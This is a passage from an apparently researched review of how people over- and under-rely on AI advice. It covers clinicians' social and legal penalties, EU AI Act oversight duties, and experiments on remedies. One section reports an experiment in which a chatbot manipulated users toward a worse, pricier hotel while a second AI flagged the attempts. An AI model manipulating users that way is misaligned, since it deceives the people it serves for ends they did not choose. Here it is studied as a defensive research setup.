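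Practising clinicians judge each other in a similar way. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, asked 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins to rate a doctor who prescribed a new drug for a patient with diabetes. The doctor either used no generative AI, used it to check a decision, or used it as the main decision-making tool.

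| Use of generative AI | Clinical skill (1–7) | Overall competence (1–7) | Healthcare experience provided (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.93 | 5.99 | 4.48 |
| To check a decision | 4.99 | 4.94 | 3.72 |
| As the main tool | 3.79 | 3.71 | 3.08 |

For clinical skill, the gap between the top and bottom rows is very large, about 1.5 times the spread of individual ratings. The gap between the top two rows is about 0.6 times the spread, so describing the AI as a check removed a little over half of the penalty.

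Some of the penalty may be fair. The raters knew almost nothing else about the doctor, and someone who hands the main decision to a chatbot may well be less skilled than someone who doesn't need to. The raters also had only modest faith in the technology, scoring its usefulness for accurate assessment at 4.30 out of 7, barely above the midpoint. The penalty for checking is harder to defend this way, because that doctor had already reached a decision alone.

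Yang and colleagues collected the ratings in August and September 2024 through a mailing list of about 4,000 clinicians. Only about 7% completed the survey, and attitudes may have changed since.

Patients also care about what the doctor does with the advice. Nurek and Kostopoulou (2023), in *How the UK public views the use of diagnostic decision aids*, asked 730 British adults to imagine seeing a GP about stomach pain and constipation. A computer program listed several possible causes, one of them serious, and recommended a test to rule that one out. When the test was non-invasive, participants whose doctor ordered it were about 20 points more satisfied, on a 0–100 scale, than those whose doctor did not. After participants learned the diagnosis, the gap was about 17 points if the disease was harmless and 31 if it was serious.

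This doesn't contradict Arkes and colleagues, because every doctor in the British scenario used the program. It also may not show that patients want doctors to follow a computer's advice, because following it always meant ordering a test and participants may have just liked a thorough doctor. They were more satisfied when the program recommended an invasive test, which fits that explanation.

### The social cost of using AI at work

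Workers outside medicine expect the same penalty and try to avoid it. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 people, and *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes each one.

In the first, 497 people imagined doing a task with either a generative AI tool or an ordinary dashboard. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and colleagues to think them lazier, less competent and easier to replace. They also said they would be less willing to reveal which tool they had used. In the second, 1,215 people rated invented employees who had received help from AI, from a colleague or from nobody. They rated the AI users as lazier and less competent than both other groups, much as Shaffer's participants had distinguished between a computer and a colleague.

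In the third experiment, another 1,718 people acted as hiring managers and chose between candidates who used AI every day and candidates who never did, knowing that their own pay depended on how well the chosen candidate performed. Managers who did not use AI tended to prefer candidates who didn't use it either, while managers who used it often were more likely to choose the daily users. In the fourth experiment, the penalty for using AI disappeared when the job was digital and clearly suited to AI, such as sending personalised emails, and AI users had a slight advantage.

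The penalty should therefore shrink as more managers use AI themselves, if using it improves their opinion of others who do. The experiments can't establish this, because people who already thought well of AI users may have been the first to use it. Reif also told Dolan that the evaluators were giving first impressions of a stranger. A colleague with a long record of good work might face a smaller penalty.

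Reviewers who can inspect the work itself also mark down AI users. In *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) gave reviewers identical code and varied only what they were told about how an engineer had produced it. Reviewers rated the engineer's competence 9% lower on average when they believed the engineer had used AI. The penalty was larger for women and older workers, whereas Reif and colleagues found that age and gender made no difference.

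The evidence so far concerns opinions, but *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) tests whether worry about appearances changes how people use a tool. Almog hired 450 remote workers in the United States to sort images with the help of AI recommendations. An evaluator's feedback would affect whether they got more work, and some workers knew that the evaluator would see how much they had relied on the AI.

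Workers whose reliance on the AI was visible to an evaluator followed its recommendations less often and performed measurably worse, even though they knew the evaluator had been told to judge how accurate they would be at the same AI-assisted task. Workers feared that relying heavily on the AI would suggest a lack of confidence in their own judgement. Assuring the evaluator that the workers had strong records did not solve the problem.

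This is the best evidence that concern for reputation causes under-reliance, because the tool and the task stayed the same and only the audience changed. But image-sorting contractors have little professional standing to protect, and a senior consultant might react more strongly or not care at all.

### What mock jurors think of doctors who overrule AI

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, November 2026) reported that doctors who overrule an AI may be more likely to lose malpractice suits. The evidence comes from mock trials by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 members of the public read about two radiologists, one who missed bleeding in a patient's brain and one who missed an abnormality in a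 patient's chest, and decided whether each was liable. Bettelheim identifies the chest abnormality as a lung cancer, from which the patient died.

In the brain case, 56% sided with the patient when the description did not mention AI, 50% when an AI had also missed the bleed, and 72.9% when the AI had found the bleed but the radiologist had not. In the lung case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer.

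Participants sided against the radiologist less often when they knew how often the AI erred. When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, telling participants how often the AI's all-clear results were wrong reduced the share siding with the patient from a half to a third. Knowing the AI's error rate also made participants less likely to side against radiologists who had disagreed with it. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume AI is always right until they see such figures.

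Participants decided alone, whereas real jurors deliberate, and a group can exaggerate its members' leanings. Suppose a court drew 12 jurors at random from people like these participants. Before discussion, most of the 12 would side with the patient about 56% of the time if the case involved no AI, and about 92% of the time if the AI had found the bleed. The gap between the two cases would grow from 17 percentage points for individuals to 36 for juries. A real trial would also include lawyers and expert witnesses, who might narrow the gap by explaining how often the AI raises false alarms.

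Jurors also seem to care about how the radiologist used the AI. A follow-up study, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, gave 282 people the same brain case, in which the radiologist missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. When the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7% of participants sided with the patient. When the radiologist read it alone first and then again with the AI's result, 52.9% did. The second figure is close to the rate in the earlier study when nobody mentioned AI, so an independent first reading may remove most of the penalty. Practices would have to weigh this protection against efficiency, one of the main reasons for buying the AI, as Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* points out.

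### When the AI recommends unusual treatment

Legal scholars had earlier feared the opposite problem. Malpractice law favours standard care, so a doctor who followed an AI's unusual recommendation might face more blame if the patient came to harm. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested this in March 2020 with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 American adults, reported in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital used an AI to recommend chemotherapy doses. The AI recommended either a standard dose (900 mg every three weeks) or a non-standard one (4,500 mg), and the doctor either accepted the advice or gave the other dose. The treatment always harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision, with higher ratings meaning less risk of liability.

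In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with American adults, German adults and German physicians. They included physicians because German courts have no lay juries and rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

| Dose given | Followed the AI? | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
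|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | No | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Non-standard | Yes | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard | No | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In 2020, following the AI's advice raised the doctor's rating by 1.22 points, whichever dose the doctor gave. That is 0.76 standard deviations for the standard dose and 0.67 for the nonstandard dose. Giving the standard dose raised the rating by 0.68 points, so American participants put more weight on agreement with the AI than with ordinary practice. A doctor who refused unusual advice and gave the standard dose was rated slightly lower than one who accepted the advice.

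By 2023, the benefit of following the AI had shrunk to 0.42 points among American adults. The fall is too large to be chance, but it may not reflect a change in attitudes because the two studies worded the question differently. In 2023, these adults found refusing unusual advice about as acceptable as taking it. The benefit of following the AI, averaged over the two doses, was about half a point among German physicians and 0.2 points among German adults.

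Tobia and colleagues point out that the AI's advice was wrong in both cases where the doctor accepted it, and right in both cases where the doctor refused it. Participants were more forgiving of doctors who followed bad advice than of doctors who refused good advice, which gives doctors some protection when they over-rely on a tool.

These ratings are very different from verdicts. Most malpractice claims settle before a jury hears them, although both sides negotiate with a likely verdict in mind. Tobia's and Tacconelli's participants each judged one invented case without hearing witnesses. Bettelheim reports that few real precedents exist for AI and malpractice in fields such as radiology, so nobody can yet compare the mock cases with a body of real ones.

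### How the same doctor can face both penalties

An experiment by Pezzo and Pezzo, which Nurek and Kostopoulou describe, suggests that the two penalties are connected because people give a decision aid some of the blame for a bad outcome and some of the credit for a good one. Psychology students judged a doctor who missed a diagnosis less negligent if the doctor had followed an aid than if the story did not mention one. When the aid led to the correct diagnosis, however, they thought less of the doctor's decision.

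Most decisions turn out well, so in ordinary work the loss of credit for using AI matters more than the risk of legal blame. Colleagues compare a doctor who used AI with one who managed without it. Jurors, who see only cases that ended badly, compare what the doctor did with what the AI advised. A doctor could therefore lose colleagues' respect for consulting an AI, and could also lose a lawsuit for overruling its advice.

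Which penalty affects behaviour more probably depends on how the organisation has set up the tool. If using it is optional and colleagues can see who does, people who worry about looking weak have a reason not to open it. If it is optional and private, they can use it and keep quiet, as Reif's participants said they would. If the software shows its advice automatically in every case, colleagues can't judge a person's ability by whether they use it, but overruling it may leave a record that a lawyer can find, which encourages people to defer to it.

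An optional tool that keeps a record could discourage use for both reasons, since a doctor who never opens it has no advice to go against. Avoiding the tool would be risky if courts began to blame doctors for not consulting one that was available. The experiments by Tobia and Tacconelli didn't test whether courts would do so, because the AI had given its advice in every version.

Fear of a lawsuit also pushes radiologists more toward acting on an AI's flags than toward dismissing them. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans that a radiologist thinks are clear, and it is right about two of them. A radiologist who dismisses all 100 flags is correct 98 times but gets no legal benefit from it. The two patients with missed bleeds have a reason to sue, and the AI's flags would strengthen their cases. Ordering a second scan for everyone protects the radiologist, but patients and insurers pay for 98 unnecessary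 scans. Bernstein told Bettelheim that he worries about this kind of *defensive medicine*.

An AI's all-clear gives much less protection. In the brain case, when the AI also found no bleed, the share of jurors siding with the patient fell only from 56% to 50%. A radiologist who suspects a bleed that the AI has missed therefore has little legal reason to defer to it. The breast radiologists at Urbanside behaved partly as this predicts. They would not cancel a biopsy just because the AI had left an area unmarked, but they also dismissed many of its marks, despite working in a country with malpractice juries. Fear of blame evidently did not outweigh their time pressure and their low opinion of the marks.

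### The legal duty to oversee AI

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes overruling an AI part of somebody's job. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it for faults and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, decide not to use it in a particular situation, and stop it safely.

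The article requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system makes recommendations for a human decision. It does not mention under-reliance. For systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

Article 26 also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The requirement for authority matters because staff at Duke and Leiden received warnings but lacked the power to act on them.

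These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, credit scoring and the dispatch of ambulances, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under European safety laws.

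Awareness of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. The physicians in Pakistan did much worse with flawed advice than with sound advice, despite their training. The right to overrule a system may also be hard to use. Tacconelli's participants judged doctors somewhat more harshly for refusing an AI's advice, so an overseer who overrules the system could face more blame if the patient is harmed.

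In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and argued that they have two flaws. The first is that people mostly can't do what the policies expect, because they are poor at judging which outputs are wrong. The second, which follows from the first, is that the promise of oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a tool it should have rejected, because the agency can defend an inaccurate or unfair algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. If the tool then causes harm, the agency and the developer can blame the person who was supposed to catch the mistake.

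Bettelheim cites researchers at Johns Hopkins who found that people surveyed consistently held physicians more liable than the companies that sold the AI, the health systems that adopted it or the regulators. The American Medical Association has asked for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. Such a shield would make overruling an AI less risky for doctors, but it could give them less reason to check its advice.

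Green proposes that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that the planned oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the plan.

The best reply to Green is that some faults appear only after approval, when a person may be the only safeguard left. In Allegheny County, a software fault made some families' scores too low, but call workers still investigated many of those families. The fault arose after launch, so an earlier review could not have found it. Besides human oversight, the AI Act sets requirements for accuracy, data quality and risk management, and a developer can't use oversight to excuse a system that fails them.

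The reply weakens Green's claim that people can't oversee algorithms, but not his demand for evidence. Many overseers will have less information of their own than the Allegheny workers did. Article 14 calls for effective oversight but doesn't require anyone to measure how many of a system's errors its overseers catch. Even the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment were usually wrong when the AI was. A regulator who required error-catching to be measured would have to decide whether a result like that counts as effective oversight.

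## Experiments that change the tool, the team or the rules

Green wants agencies to show that human oversight works before they rely on it. Experiments on remedies can provide that evidence, and they also test explanations of why people misuse advice. For example, a pause should help if people follow bad advice because they don't stop to think, and telling them how accurate the tool is should help if they refuse good advice because they don't know.

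If researchers measure only over-reliance, a remedy can seem to work merely by making people more suspicious of all recommendations. Suppose a tool makes 100 recommendations, 80 of them correct, and staff follow 90% of both the correct and the wrong ones. They accept 18 wrong recommendations and refuse 8 correct ones. After a warning, they follow 70% of both kinds. They now accept 14 wrong recommendations, four fewer than before, but refuse 24 correct ones, 16 more.

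*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared AI that recommended an answer with AI that helped people weigh the evidence for possible answers. People performed equally well with both, but recommendations made them more inclined to answer yes. People who knew more about the task were better at telling cases apart, but recommendations still made them more inclined to say yes.

Attempts to correct how much people rely on AI often fail. In the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven interventions made reliance more appropriate, five made it less appropriate and six had no clear effect.

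### Explaining the advice

Explanations can help people spot flaws in an AI's advice, but they can also make wrong answers more convincing. Chen and colleagues added explanations to GPT-4's judgements of tutors' praise. Written reasoning led people to accept more of its wrong answers, while highlighting the relevant words had no notable effect. Tutors resisted wrong answers better than online workers when both groups saw only the AI's label, but the groups did not differ significantly when they saw its reasoning.

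*AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. Steyvers and colleagues, cited in *Who Does What?*, found that explanations lead people to overestimate how accurate a language model's answers are.

Explanations seem to help most when they make an answer easy to check. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduce over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer takes less effort than solving the problem. The lung radiologists at Urbanside had a similar advantage, because a circle on the scan showed them exactly where to look. But a doctor who reads a paragraph on why a patient might have sepsis still has to examine the patient. These results fit the view that people accept bad advice partly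 because checking it is too much work.

### Saying how reliable the tool is

In *Beyond Predictions* (2025), Behzad, Gurney and colleagues asked 272 online participants whether various Californians earned more than $80,000. Participants saw facts such as each person's age, education and working hours. Most also saw predictions from an AI that was right in 32 of 40 cases. Some of them saw no other information about the AI. Others also saw its overall accuracy (80%), its confidence in each prediction, or its accuracy for similar people.

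The researchers showed four of the AI's eight mistakes with a confidence or similar-case figure below 80%, a fair warning that the AI might be wrong. They showed the other four with misleadingly high figures. The last three columns of the table give the odds of following the AI, relative to the odds for people who saw only its prediction.

| Shown with the prediction | Average score | Correct advice | Wrong advice, low figure | Wrong advice, high figure |
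|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Confidence | 82.5% | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Accuracy in similar cases | 81.5% | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

Stating the tool's overall accuracy raised agreement with right and wrong advice by about the same amount, although the increases for wrong advice could be due to chance. When shown figures for individual cases, people accepted more correct advice without accepting significantly more wrong advice overall, because justified warnings offset the misleading figures. Some under-reliance therefore seems to come from not knowing which recommendations to trust.

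The gain in accuracy is less certain. People without AI averaged 78.0%, and both groups with case-by-case figures did significantly better, but the researchers recruited the people without AI separately instead of assigning them at random. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, the group shown confidence figures scored 3.5 points higher and the group shown figures for similar cases scored 2.5 points higher. By a rough calculation, only the 3.5-point gain is statistically significant, and only barely.

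*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) uses this experiment to recommend that medical AI show doctors how it performed in similar past cases. Its abstract does not mention that confidence scores helped at least as much. The paper also calls similar-case information especially valuable when the AI is wrong but confident. In those cases, the information misled people more than showing no figure at all. It misled them less than the confidence score did, but that difference could be due to chance. The participants were not doctors, and they learned after every decision whether they had been right, which doctors rarely do.

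A hospital would also need reliable figures. The model that estimated accuracy for similar people correctly distinguished the AI's right predictions from its wrong ones only 66% of the time.

### Advice that people can adjust or ignore

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested a remedy for the aversion they had found earlier. Participants again chose between a statistical model's forecasts and their own. They were much more likely to choose the model's forecasts if they could adjust them, even slightly, and how much they could adjust them made little difference. Participants' forecasts improved because more of them used the model.

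This suggests that people sometimes refuse an algorithm because they want some control, even when its accuracy has not changed. Users of Nokia's CabCon similarly complained that they could not easily correct its cable designs. However, allowing small adjustments does little to prevent over-reliance, because someone who can move a forecast by only a few points can't correct a large mistake.

Changing the wording of advice can also make it easier to ignore. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to a mental-health emergency. Their decisions were unbiased without AI. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups called the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the AI only flagged a feature of the case, their decisions stayed unbiased.

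The biased recommendations therefore affected people through their wording as well as their content. But staff may ignore correct flags as easily as biased ones, so a hospital that switched to flags would need to check that staff still used the correct ones.

### Making people answer first

Psychologists call a step that interrupts quick, automatic judgement a *cognitive forcing function*. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes the best-known test of these steps with AI, which Zana Buçinca and colleagues ran. About 200 online workers looked at pictures of meals and picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, then a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

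Some workers saw the AI's suggestion and explanation at once, sometimes with a note when the AI was uncertain. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw the suggestion. The table shows how often the workers picked the right ingredient to remove. The column for cases where the AI was right is calculated from the other two.

| | All cases | AI wrong | AI right |
|---|---|---|---|
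| No AI | 42% | 49% | 40% |
| Suggestion shown at once | 56% | 8% | 72% |
| Forcing step first | 57% | 27% | 67% |

Forcing reduced agreement with the AI's wrong suggestions from 64% to 48%. But even with forcing, people were much less accurate with a wrong suggestion than with no AI.

Forcing also seems to have made people less accurate when the AI was right. They gained 19 points on the quarter of cases where the AI was wrong and lost about five on the rest, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. At those rates, forcing helps only if the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time. With an AI that is wrong 5% of the time, it would make people about four points less accurate. The five-point loss is a rough figure, though, and may partly be due to chance.

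The results support the idea that people over-rely because they don't think hard enough about the advice. But the three forcing steps did not differ significantly, so the results don't show that answering first is the best remedy. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, people who enjoy mentally demanding tasks benefit more from forcing. A compulsory step may therefore be least effective for people who don't enjoy such tasks, although they have the greatest need to slow down.

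Doctors can benefit from AI whether it gives the first or the second opinion. In a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium*, both arrangements improved diagnoses compared with conventional resources. In Chanda and colleagues' test of CORA, physicians answered first, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw CORA's answers. No group saw CORA's answers first, so we cannot tell whether answering first protected the physicians from its mistakes.

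Doctors can still reconsider after giving an initial answer. In *Assessing the impact of AI on physician decision-making for mental health treatment*, Ryan, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 420 primary care physicians a description of a patient with psychiatric symptoms. The physicians were more likely to change their decision when the AI disagreed with their first assessment, especially if it recommended treatment. They may have found the advice persuasive, or they may have thought it safer to treat a patient than not to.

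Confidence can make people less willing to change a first answer, even when the AI is right. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that the more confident people were in their first answer, the lower their odds of switching to a different answer from the AI (odds ratio 0.58), after adjusting for whether the person and the AI were correct. The study had only 27 participants. In an experiment by Pfeiffer and colleagues (2000), doctoral psychology students were more likely to ask questions that would confirm a diagnosis if they had suggested it themselves. The student teams that agreed on an answer before seeing the AI's also rejected correct advice more often.

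Newer tests of forcing have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* reports that in an experiment by Vejandla and colleagues, also on mental-health emergencies, forcing did not reduce the effect of biased AI.

### Warnings and training

In the main experiment of *AI Watchdog*, 150 people used a chatbot that tried to manipulate them, for example by steering them towards a worse hotel. Some read about manipulation beforehand. Others received a warning whenever a second AI detected an attempt. Half of each group also had to write something, either in advance or in reply to the warning.

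People without protection followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. Those who received a warning they could simply dismiss followed 53.7%. Those who had to write a reply followed 63.0%, which was not significantly different from either of the other groups. Half of the people without protection chose a more expensive, lower-rated hotel, compared with 13% of those who saw the simple warning.

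The warning may have worked because it arrived just when people needed it. It did not make them better at reporting manipulation, and 80% of all participants never reported any. The measure of the warning's effect counted only manipulative recommendations, so someone who had become suspicious of everything the chatbot said would also have scored well. The second AI also made mistakes, agreeing with the script's labels only about 80% of the time.

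General warnings about AI error also reduced how much people adopted an AI's bias in three experiments set in a medical context (Vicente and Matute, 2026, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*). If warnings have the same effect on physicians, the ones who kept following a wrong "highly sensitive" label may have done so partly because nobody had warned them.

The effect of training is harder to judge because neither result isolates it. All the physicians in the Pakistani trial had taken the course, and Penda improved its software while coaching officers. A fair test would train a randomly chosen half of the staff and then give everyone the same mixture of good and bad advice.

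### A machine that argues with the group

Groups sometimes ask one member to play devil's advocate, but that person may argue half-heartedly or worry about annoying colleagues. A chatbot can play the role without social risk. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, tested a chatbot in this role with 120 groups of two or three people, who were again predicting whether defendants would reoffend.

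Each person first made a private prediction. The group then saw a prediction from an AI called RiskComp, discussed the case and decided by majority. Some groups had a devil's advocate based on GPT-3.5, an early language model. It argued against either RiskComp or the group's initial majority. Depending on the group, it raised three objections at the start or replied throughout the discussion.

Only the chatbot that kept arguing against RiskComp significantly improved accuracy. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, or at most about 7 percentage points, and was borderline significant (*p* = 0.047). Chiang and colleagues made 12 comparisons, testing four versions of the chatbot against groups without one on three measures each, so one result like this could easily be chance.

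How often groups followed wrong predictions did not significantly change. Groups that saw only the opening objections to RiskComp seemed to follow its correct predictions slightly more often, but this difference was not quite significant. Perhaps weak objections reassured people that the prediction was sound.

The researchers had also given RiskComp a blind spot by leaving Black defendants with fewer than ten prior adult offences out of its training data. In the cases used for the experiment, its predictions were correct for 37.5% of these defendants and 62.5% of the others. Most of the gain in accuracy came from the other defendants. The chatbot had access to RiskComp's predictions but not to information about its training, and it objected whether a prediction was right or wrong. Its objections therefore didn't help the group identify which predictions to reject, whereas a second AI that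 disagrees only in some cases can.

People did not enjoy the arguments. Members of the best-performing groups thought they had done worst, and they rated their teammates' information as less useful than groups without a chatbot did (3.82 out of 5, compared with 4.41). They also wrote about 200 more words. When a chatbot kept repeating itself, one participant suggested ignoring it.

### Fewer alerts and different responsibilities

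Hospitals often respond to alert fatigue by switching off alerts that staff nearly always override. This lowers the override rate even if nobody behaves differently. Suppose staff override 900 of 1,000 alerts, and the hospital removes 500 that everyone overrides. If staff treat the remaining 500 as before, they override 400 of them, and the rate falls from 90% to 80%.

To find out whether fatigue was the cause, the hospital would have to check whether staff responded better to the alerts it kept. It should also count the true alerts it removed. If it removed a tenth of them, staff would need to act on 11% more of the remaining true alerts to help as many patients as before.

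Another approach is to change what people are accountable for. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick used their simulated flight task again. Students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation-bias errors. This suggests that part of the problem was a lack of effort. In that task, students could reliably catch the automated aid's mistakes by checking the gauges. People with no other evidence to check would gain less from trying harder.

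Accountability can also make decisions worse, as it did when Almog's workers knew that an evaluator could see how much they relied on AI. This gave them a reason to look independent, rather than the reason to be right that Skitka's students had. An employer who wants accountability to improve decisions has to judge staff by whether their decisions were correct, which is difficult when the right answer emerges months later or never. Counting how often staff agree with the tool is easier but, like Penda's ranking, it rewards them for following bad advice.

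### The cost of checking

Most of these remedies give people more to do. One of Buçinca's forcing steps, the 30-second wait, would add 50 minutes to a radiologist's day of 100 cases. Doctors may also spend longer on a case simply because they have AI. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians with GPT-4 managed patients better but took longer.

People also dislike the extra effort. Communications of the ACM reports that Louise David and colleagues analysed more than 100 studies and found that people generally prefer to avoid mental effort. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the forcing steps that best reduced over-reliance often struck people as frustrating or cumbersome. The ophthalmologists interviewed for *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023) recognised the danger of anchoring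 on an AI's answer, but worried that safeguards would lengthen procedures. They disagreed about whether the safeguards would make diagnoses more accurate.

Most of the remedies were tested on online participants or with written cases, and few of those people could stop using the tool, as staff at work often can. Suppose a tool improves decisions by 3 percentage points when people use it, and they use it in 60% of cases, for an overall gain of 1.8 points. Requiring staff to give their own answer first raises the benefit to 4 points per use, but it irritates them and use falls to 40%. The overall gain drops to 1.6 points, although the remedy would have appeared to work in an experiment that required everyone to use the tool.
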